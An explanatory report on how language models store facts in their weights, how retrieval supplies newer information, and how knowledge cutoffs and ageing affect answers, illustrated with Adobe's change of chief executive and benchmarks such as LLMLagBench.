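# Frozen knowledge in language models, retrieval, and whether updated weights can track a changing culture

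## Frozen weights, retrieval and the question about culture

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing that its developer collects up to some date. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use it, even as the world changes. Companies replace their chief executives, words gain new meanings, and jokes that once passed without comment begin to offend. Developers can respond by supplying the model with newer documents when someone asks a question, or by training it further to change its weights. How well either method works may depend on what has changed, since a new chief executive is much easier to look up than a new sense of what is rude.

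### How training sets the weights

A language model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of small linked processing units. The strength of each link is a number called a weight, or parameter (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Together, the weights determine what text the model produces in response to any input text.

Training sets them in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, an exercise in guessing the next word. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (For the Claude models a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a page of definitions from the company that makes them.) The model receives the opening of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next,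 then adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have scored higher. In symbols, with θ standing for all the weights together, pretraining searches for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and the sum runs over the training text. Suppose the text contains the words "Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen", and treat the surname as a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it falls to about 0.1. After training on enough sentences like this, the model can complete the name unaided, although nobody entered it as a fact.

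Models also learn style during pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that has trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry to recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. Models learn facts and ways of speaking through the same guessing exercise and store both in the same weights.

For a leading model, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not very good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Much of this is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it begins to reproduce their patterns. Another common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more sample texts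 and training favours outputs that resemble the higher-ranked ones. The rankings reflect what the raters considered helpful, polite or out of place at the time.

Once a model is in use, its weights are frozen, meaning they no longer change. Running text through the model, which engineers call inference, reads the weights without altering them. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of that conversation's text, but the next user gets the same weights.

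In principle, developers could train a model continuously. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) write in *RAG or Learning?* that this is hard because repeated retraining takes a great deal of computation and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on new material. Developers do revise models after release, often by continual fine-tuning, and also connect them to databases of recent facts. "Frozen" therefore describes a model between revisions.

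### Three sources for one answer

In early September 2026 Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop, appointed Anil Chakravarthy president and chief executive from 1 December (Fortune, 2026). His predecessor, Shantanu Narayen, had led the company for 18 years, according to *Who Is Anil Chakravarthy?* (Kanchwala, 2026). An assistant asked in December 2026 "Who is the chief executive of Adobe?" can draw its answer from three places.

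One is the weights, and what a model can state from them alone is called its parametric knowledge. If the model's knowledge cutoff, the date developers publish for the end of its training text, is before September 2026, the model will almost certainly name Narayen, and nothing inside the model will indicate that the answer is out of date. A slightly later cutoff would not guarantee the right answer, because the training text would include only a few weeks of articles about the succession alongside 18 years of articles that call Narayen the chief executive.

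The answer can also come from text that the user supplies. A model's context window is all the text it can read at once, including the question. Anthropic describes it as a "working memory", as opposed to the body of text used in training. A user might paste in *Adobe picks an enterprise data leader to run Photoshop's owner* (Stan, 2026), which gives 1 December as the date of the handover. The model can now answer "Chakravarthy" with its weights unchanged, provided it also has today's date. In October, the same article would have supported the answer "Narayen". The model no longer has the article once the conversation ends.

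Finally, the assistant can look the answer up, which takes more than a model alone. ChatGPT, for instance, joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A search finds a recent page on Adobe, and the software copies the relevant passage into the context window. The model then handles the passage as it would a pasted article, but a search procedure, rather than the user, has to pick the right page out of a great many, including thousands that name Narayen.

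It can be hard to tell whether an answer came from the weights or the retrieved documents, because the two often agree. Researchers therefore give the model a document containing a wrong answer, such as "Milan" in one example from *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024). If the model repeats the wrong answer, it has copied from the context, and if it gives the original answer, it has relied on its weights. Atlas, the retrieval-based model in that study, sometimes copied from the context and sometimes relied on its weights.

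### Retrieval-augmented generation

The general name for the third route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When someone asks a question, the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents come from a searchable collection, the datastore, which may be a company's own files, an encyclopedia or an index of the web. Either separate software does the searching or the model issues the query itself through a search tool. In both cases, keeping the system current means keeping the datastore current.

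The name goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They were not the first to attach a search component to a language model, and they cite REALM, a slightly earlier system, as a forerunner. Their own system paired BART, a text generator with 400 million weights, with an index of Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. They called the generator's weights its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. The first compresses what it has taken in into a fixed set of parameters, while the second keeps the text itself, where people can read it and rewrite it. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x combines the two:

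p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the few passages z that the search component, or retriever, ranks highest. The factor p_η is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, and p_θ is the probability the generator gives to the answer, given the question and that passage. An answer scores well if the passages with the most weight make it likely.

Lewis and colleagues then ran a test close to the Adobe question. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" They changed only the index, using Wikipedia from the earlier date and then from the later one.

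| Share of correct answers | 2016 index | 2018 index |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders in office in 2016 | 70% | 12% |
| Leaders in office in 2018 | 4% | 68% |

The answers changed with the index without any retraining, but about three in ten were wrong even with the matching index. The weights still mattered. On a standard set of search-engine questions, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the generator had to supply it from its weights, and the system was right in 11.8% of those cases.

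The 2020 system is now obsolete, but researchers still use its distinction. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, treat pretraining and retrieval as two uses for the same text, so a developer can train on a document or hold it back for lookup. They trained small models, of up to 3 billion weights, and gave some of the larger ones a datastore of text those models had already seen in pretraining. This provided 72–92% of the benefit of a datastore of unseen text. Most of the gain therefore came from having the wording available again, which suggests that weights keep only a partial record of the text they were trained on. The study did not test whether this holds for models many times larger.

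Opinions differ on how much knowledge the weights should hold. Crespin (2026), in *KARLA*, argues for keeping factual values out of them as far as possible, because facts stored there are hard to inspect, correct or update one at a time. In that design the model interprets the question and writes the reply, but takes the fact from a database of short three-part statements. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) makes the opposite case, arguing that retrieval adds machinery, storage and delay, and that a model may be better at relating pieces of knowledge to one another when it holds them all in its weights. This argument is about the long run, since the same paper finds that models answering from memory still do substantially worse than models given the right document. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) takes a middle position, using retrieved documents to teach an added parametric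 memory so that the system can reuse what it looked up without searching again.

### Two questions

The first question is whether retrieval, further training on newer text, or knowledge editing best supplies a model with new facts. Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that the model states one fact differently. A good method would give the new answer soon after a fact changes, at an acceptable cost. It would also keep the old answer available for questions about the past, such as who ran Adobe in 2020. Liu and colleagues explicitly say that models need to keep past knowledge and get the order of events right, as well as state the latest value.

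The second question is whether a model whose weights are fixed, or updated only occasionally, can reflect a culture that keeps changing. Culture here means a population's language, attitudes and norms, such as what its members call things, what they approve of, and how they expect to be spoken to.

The second question is harder than the first. In a database of the kind that Crespin proposes, the news about Adobe fits on one line: Adobe, chief executive, Anil Chakravarthy. By contrast, some people read the full stop at the end of a very short text message, such as "Fine.", as ordinary punctuation, while others read it as a sign of annoyance. Which reading prevails depends on the reader's age, how well the two people know each other, and the year. No company announces a change in this convention, and it doesn't happen on a specific date. The evidence is scattered across an enormous number of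 messages, most of them private, and the recipients' reactions. A search may well turn up an article on the subject, but it will be one writer's account of some group of people at some earlier time.

Something in the request also has to trigger a lookup. A question about Adobe contains the word to search for, but a request to draft a two-word reply to a colleague doesn't mention punctuation, so it doesn't trigger a search. Whether the reply ends with a full stop then depends on habits stored in the weights during pretraining and post-training. The same is true of tone, jokes, and the choice between an older and a newer name for a group of people. Such conventions affect nearly everything an assistant writes, whether or not anyone mentions them.

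Testing is harder too. An examiner can mark the Adobe answer right or wrong, but for the full stop the model should match a range of reactions across a population, and somebody has to decide which population counts. Lewis and colleagues' world-leader test is about as favourable to retrieval as a test can be, because each post has one correct name and the encyclopedia lists it. Applying its result to manners would require further evidence.

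Retrieval may still handle culture better than this example suggests. Opinion polls, style guides and dictionaries record parts of a culture, and a search can find them. A model with a few hundred recent messages from the right group in its context window might also infer the convention and follow it, much as a newcomer to an office does. Newer weights might not solve the problem either. A year of new text is a small addition to decades of older writing, and post-training may then shift the model's manner back towards what its raters preferred.

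## How training stores facts in a model's weights

Training stores a fact by making many small corrections to the weights. Suppose a developer trains a new model on text that includes the news from Adobe, and one article contains the words "Adobe's chief executive, Anil Chakravarthy". Most articles about the company have "Shantanu" after the comma, so the model gives "Anil" a low probability and the penalty is high. The training software works backwards through the network to calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the penalty, then moves each weight a tiny distance in the better direction.

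Training on later passages, about football or tax law, changes the same weights and undoes part of the gain. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining text and tracked the probability the model gave each one. The model's knowledge built up through many "micro-updates", which faded unless the fact appeared again. With enough repetition, the gains exceed the losses. When a user later asks who runs Adobe, the model processes the question with the adjusted weights, and "Anil" is the most likely continuation.

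*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives an idea of how much repetition it takes to store a fact. In models with 360 million weights, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so each exposure added less than the one before.

### Where recall happens

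Most current language models are networks of a type called transformers, in which each token enters as a list of numbers called an embedding. In every layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, so that the position after "chief executive" can take in the word "Adobe". A feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Leaving out some constants, its formula is:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

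Here x is the list of numbers at one position, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple function that typically removes or shrinks negative scores. Each row of K is a "key" that scores highly when x resembles it. The layer multiplies each row of V, a "value", by the score of the corresponding key and adds up the results. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that keys respond to patterns in the text so far and that values favour the tokens that tend to follow them. On this account, the words "Adobe's chief executive" activate certain keys, whose values raise the probability of a name.

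Later experiments supported part of this account. Researchers interfered with a model's internal activity during recall and identified feed-forward layers in the middle of the network as the main place where it stores links between a subject and its attributes. Attention appeared to carry information about the subject to the place where the model produces the answer. ROME and other editing methods build on these findings.

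How models store facts is far from settled. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on random facts and found a different arrangement. The subject's embedding held all its attributes at once, and the feed-forward part selected the requested one. When the researchers froze the feed-forward part and supplied suitable embeddings for entirely new facts, it still selected the right answers, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models with no feed-forward layers still stored nearly as much per weight after long training. Both results come from artificial data, and a large commercial model may well combine several arrangements. There is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers matter for recall in ordinary models, but much less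 evidence that any one fact has its own weights. A survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), reports the hypothesis that several unrelated facts can share the same keys.

### Mentions and wording

A model may fail to recall some facts about a subject even if its training data mentions the subject often. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested many models on names and founding or opening years of universities, bridges, museums and similar entities. For those with Wikipedia pages in 16 or more languages, the models got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the years. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them give the year it opened. Li concludes that recall depends on how many documents state the particular fact, though the study inferred this number from indirect signs rather than counting documents.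 If so, Adobe's fame alone does little to help a model learn the name of the company's new chief executive.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that how often a fact appeared did not by itself determine whether models learned or forgot it. The paper suggested that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

Varied wording in the training text has a large effect on whether a model can answer questions about a fact. In an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with six details such as a birth date and an employer, and pretrained models on their biographies. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, written in a fixed format, the models could recite the text but failed on the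 questions, with accuracy near zero in the worst cases. Larger models and longer training did not help.

Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies with different phrasing and sentence order. The researchers examined the models' internal numbers and found that varied text had tied the details to the person's name. With a single wording, the details were spread across the surrounding words, so the model needed the rest of the passage to reach them. Varied biographies of some people even improved answers about others who had only one. Developers can get this effect by training on paraphrases. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining from the start also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions the model had never seen.

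### The reversal curse

The order in which a sentence presents a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on short statements about invented celebrities. Some statements put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and the training set included 30 paraphrases of each. The model then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. When the training statements put the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

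The failure was milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This comparison is less clean because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. Models can reverse a statement without difficulty when it is in the context window.

*DiffER* (2026) offers one explanation for the reversal curse, which is that the feed-forward memory runs from key to value and has no path back. More text alone does not solve the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many never appear in the opposite order. Its remedy was to train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

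Such remedies appear to add a second memory without changing the first. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words during training so that the model sometimes had to predict the first-named item from the second. In a version of the celebrity test, this raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 45% for Gemma 3, a 4-billion-weight chat model. Accuracy fell back to zero if the model never had to predict the first-named item during training. In models trained this way, a simple classifier given the difference between two internal representations could not tell whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two unrelated facts. This is consistent with the model storing a fact and its reverse separately, although the test would have missed a more complicated link between them.

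### Popular and obscure facts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested which facts models fail to learn. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views and put the questions to ten models without any documents to consult. GPT-3, the strongest, answered 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the best version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects, and the researchers doubted that any practical increase in size would help much with obscure ones.

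Newer models have surpassed this result, and researchers now explain the errors differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated two reasons for a wrong answer: the fact may be missing from the weights, or the model may fail to recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the missing words or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse.

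GPT-5 and Gemini 3, since superseded, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but still failed the stricter test on 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models first wrote out intermediate reasoning, which developers call thinking, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall. In the leading models, encoding rates were only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but recall rates were often more than 25 points lower. Reverse questions were harder for the models to answer than direct ones, but the models recognised the right answer in a multiple-choice list equally well for both.

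So a model that fails on an obscure subject may still hold the fact. The study probably overstates somewhat how much the models know, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and much of what people want to know has no encyclopedia article. It also excluded facts that change over time, so it gives no direct evidence on how well a new answer replaces an old one.

### How much the weights can hold

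Researchers measure capacity in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. In the 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li drew each invented person's details at random from lists of known length: 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study, 263 employers and two pronouns. The employer fixed the city of work, which therefore added nothing. Leaving aside the name, one person takes:

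log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

Models of many sizes trained on such data could store up to about 2 bits per weight if each fact had appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if each had appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how far each finished model could compress its training data. The two estimates measure different things. A random string only has to be reproduced, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts expressed in ordinary sentences. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figures work out as follows:

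| Material | Bits per weight | Total bits | Equivalent in invented biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion | 147 million |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion | 294 million |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion | not comparable |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Real models store much less than this because their training text is much messier. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, while capacity for facts seen 1,000 times fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address marks a page's source, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

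If facts take up room in the weights, the number of rare facts a model can recall should help indicate its size, which many companies keep secret. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* applies this idea with 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. At a given size, models from 2026 did not score detectably higher than models from 2023, although reasoning scores at fixed size had risen quickly.

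The size estimates for closed models are much less reliable. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the scoring code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. The finding about release dates held up in all their checks. Li accepted the criticism, and the revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Refusals also distort the results. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 892 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to later versions declining to answer more often.

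Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that a fact a model cannot state may still take up space in its weights. In Li's tests, however, thinking added only 2.3 points on average and nothing for the most obscure tier of facts. For very rare facts, the main limit may be that the model never stored them.

### What this means for updating

A developer who wants to replace Narayen with Chakravarthy has no single entry to overwrite. The old answer comes from weights that also help store other facts, and different questions can produce it through different computations. Training on "Adobe's chief executive is Anil Chakravarthy" makes the model more likely to give his name after "Adobe's chief executive is". The reversal experiments suggest that this training may do little to help the model answer "Which company does Anil Chakravarthy run?" A social convention is probably even harder to locate,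 because it has no named subject for training to attach the change to.

Facts that follow from the new one raise a similar problem. If asked where the head of Photoshop's maker went to university, a model that writes out its steps can recall the company, then its new chief executive, then that person's university. A model that answers at once must have the combination available inside the network. Ravfogel and colleagues proved for their simplified setting that this requires far more storage as the chain grows longer. Any combined answer that the model learned as a unit will still be about Narayen.

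New training can also stop a model from recalling a fact without erasing it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote twenty facts into a model one after another. For facts the model could no longer answer questions about correctly, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when first written. When the model failed every question about a fact, about two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. Interference between facts explains only part of the failure, since some of it came from broader damage to the model's abilities.

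Facts about obscure subjects are the hardest to update. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied small models during further training on new documents and found that how often a subject appeared in the original pretraining text best predicted whether an update succeeded. The models learned new facts about common subjects, then partly forgot them. They learned little about rare subjects, and some of the updates were never learned by any model.

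## Knowledge cutoffs and how a model's knowledge ages

A published knowledge cutoff is a single date, but a model's knowledge usually becomes sparser over the months before it, earlier for some subjects than for others. That knowledge then keeps getting more out of date for as long as people use the model.

### Published cutoffs

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models. The training data cutoff is the date at which the training text ends. The reliable knowledge cutoff is "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive ...", according to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The two can be months apart. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* For the larger Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the same month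 for both dates. The Fable 5.1 page doesn't explain how Anthropic decides that knowledge is reliable.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the official description of that model, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but states that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. It doesn't list those domains, so someone who asks the model about tax rules can't tell which date applies to the answer.

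Researchers use a third term, the effective cutoff, for the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given subject is reliable. Finding it requires testing the model, whereas a developer can look up the training data cutoff in its own records. A single model can have many effective cutoffs, since they can vary by subject.

### How old a model's knowledge is

The age of a model's knowledge on any day has two parts:

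age = (release date − cutoff) + (today − release date)

The age of a model's knowledge is today's date minus its cutoff date. It is useful to divide that age into the time between cutoff and release, which the developer determines, and the time since release, which grows for as long as a customer stays with the same model.

The table below applies this to five models from 2026. The dates for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and its successor come from the company's documentation. The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Axios reported the model's release in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The cutoff for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a directory entry based on OpenAI's model pages. Where a developer gives only a month, the calculation starts from the end of that month.

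| Model | Released | Published cutoff | Age at release | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 6 months | 6½ months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | 5–6 months | 8 months |

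Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Anthropic's product page for its current Fable model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives no knowledge cutoff. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October.

Adobe announced its new chief executive in September 2026, after all five cutoffs in the table, so none of these models could name that person without a search.

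A newer model does not always have much newer knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra but moved the cutoff forward by only 18 days, so its knowledge was about two months older at release than its predecessor's had been. Cheaper models can lag much further behind. In September 2026, Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5, whose reliable cutoff was 19 months earlier, as its fastest model.

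A model's knowledge often ages more while the model is in use than between its cutoff and release. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old. A business that uses the model steadily for the year before that date will get answers based on knowledge that is, on average, eight months old.

How quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date depends on how fast the subject changes. Its knowledge of the boiling point of water does not age, because the boiling point does not change. But suppose that a certain kind of post changes hands at random, once every five years on average. After t years, the share of the model's answers about who holds these posts that will be out of date is 1 − e^(−t/5), which is about 15% after ten months and about 31% after 22 months. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge stops at January 2025, it is 22 months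 old in December 2026.

### Why reliable knowledge ends before the cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years. The first reports appear within hours, followed by analysis, court cases, encyclopedia entries, anniversary articles and passing mentions. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff includes several years of writing about 2022, but only the first few days of reports on the last week of June. Since models need many exposures to store a fact, and varied wording to answer questions about it, they learn the final months before a cutoff least well.

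Old copies of web pages add to the problem. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that a non-profit regularly extends with new crawls. A crawl from 2024 includes pages last edited in 2015 and outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it can miss versions of an article that differ by a few sentences. If ten versions of an article on Adobe survive, nine may still name the previous chief executive.

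Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, developed a way to measure the result. They took successive dated versions of the same Wikipedia articles and calculated a model's perplexity on each. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Perplexity is the penalty from pretraining, averaged over the T tokens of the text and then converted from a logarithm back into an ordinary number. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.2, its perplexity is 5, as if it were choosing between five equally likely options. The version of an article with the lowest perplexity is the one the model has learned best, and that version's date is the model's effective cutoff for that source. Cheng and colleagues found that these dates often differed from the published cutoffs, and they traced the difference to old material in new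 crawls and to near-duplicates that deduplication had missed.

The method needs the probabilities a model gives to each token, which limits it to open models, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench*. Their own test needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems.

### Finding the cutoff from a model's answers

LLMLagBench tests a model on dated news events and looks for the point where its answers get worse. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draft about 8,400 questions from the articles, then checked them all by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, or roughly seven for each week. They threw out questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a festival. One question they kept was who was shot dead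 outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human markers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 and 0.83.

With the scores in date order, an algorithm called PELT divides the timeline into segments. In its usual form for finding shifts in an average, it looks for the set of breaks that makes this sum as small as possible:

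Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × (number of breaks)

Adding breaks always makes the first term smaller, since each segment then fits its own scores better. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break unless the improvement in fit outweighs it. The number of breaks doesn't have to be set in advance.

Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table lists six of the 35 with their self-reported cutoff dates.

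| Model | Developer's cutoff | Breaks detected | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | April 2025 |
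| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

The cutoff dates that developers gave for GPT-4o and Grok-4 match the models' performance well. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on questions about events up to late 2024, after which its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. The open model gpt-oss-120b did much worse. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before the cutoff date OpenAI had given, and it still attempted about two-thirds of the questions after that point.

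Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a narrower selection of later material. If so, the model's knowledge begins to decline almost two years before its published cutoff.

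Sonnet 4's refusals weaken that explanation. It refused 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If each refusal scored zero, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it attempted in each period, so it answered fewer questions about 2023 and 2024 but no less accurately. Anthropic may have trained it to be more cautious about recent events, or the model may have been less sure of them because it had seen less text about them, and the scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

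The other is the date. Of the 35 models, 18 have a break in January or February 2023, and they come from ten developers. It would be odd for so many companies to have ended the main part of their data collection in the same few weeks. A common cause seems more likely, perhaps a change in the web text they all draw on or in the news questions themselves.

The test is also somewhat noisy, because a model can guess the winner of a tennis match half the time and the marking model sometimes accepts a plausible wrong answer. To estimate the effect, Pęzik and colleagues asked a Polish model 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It got full marks on 20, or 7.9%, which was too few to hide the break. A larger limitation is that the questions come from 11 British and American news outlets. A model's effective cutoff for Polish politics or new slang could be quite different. Pęzik and colleagues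 plan versions for individual countries, starting with Poland.

### Sudden and gradual decline

The sharp breaks in LLMLagBench contrast with the gradual decline found in earlier research. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models on news and scientific papers up to a certain date and measured their perplexity on text from the following two years. These models did worse than models whose training data included the later period, and the gap grew as the test text moved further from the training period. Making the models larger alone did not solve the problem, but updating them with new text slowed the decline.

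The two results are compatible because they come from measuring different things. Perplexity is averaged over every word in a text, and most words in a 2019 news report are as predictable to a model trained on 2017 text as those in a 2017 report. Only new names, events and expressions are harder to predict, and these build up slowly, so perplexity rises gradually. LLMLagBench tests only knowledge of new events, so scores drop sharply as soon as the training text ends. Changes in how people write or joke seem more likely to follow the gradual pattern.

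A third approach is to test models on facts that keep changing. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) asked 24 models about such facts and compared their answers with Wikidata, a public database that volunteers keep up to date. Because Wikidata also records when each fact began and ceased to be true, the comparison can separate outdated answers from ones that were never right. Outdated answers were a serious problem across the models. Slightly rewording a question could also change a model's answer, which suggests that the weights can hold both old and new values.

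This may be the most troublesome form of ageing for users, since an outdated answer looks exactly like a current one. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with a published cutoff of December 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older US standards with higher limits, and its answer included no caveat. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. The example is imperfect because the old rule is American and the new one European, but the answer would still have been bad advice for a factory manager in Germany.

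### Today's date and recent events

A model's weights don't keep track of time. The training text spans many years, and in most of it "now" means the day the author was writing. Once in use, the model can work out the date only from its context window. If the window contains no date, the model will probably guess one within the period its training text covers. That guess will be too early, because every model in the table of current models was released at least two months after its cutoff.

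Models also often misreport their own cutoffs. In LLMLagBench, 34 models showed at least one break, and 20 of them gave a cutoff earlier than their last break. The thin coverage of recent months probably explains part of this. Text about older chatbots is another likely cause, because a model trained on many statements that an AI assistant's knowledge ends in September 2021 may repeat that date. September 2021 was the developer's cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and gpt-oss-120b gave the same date four years later.

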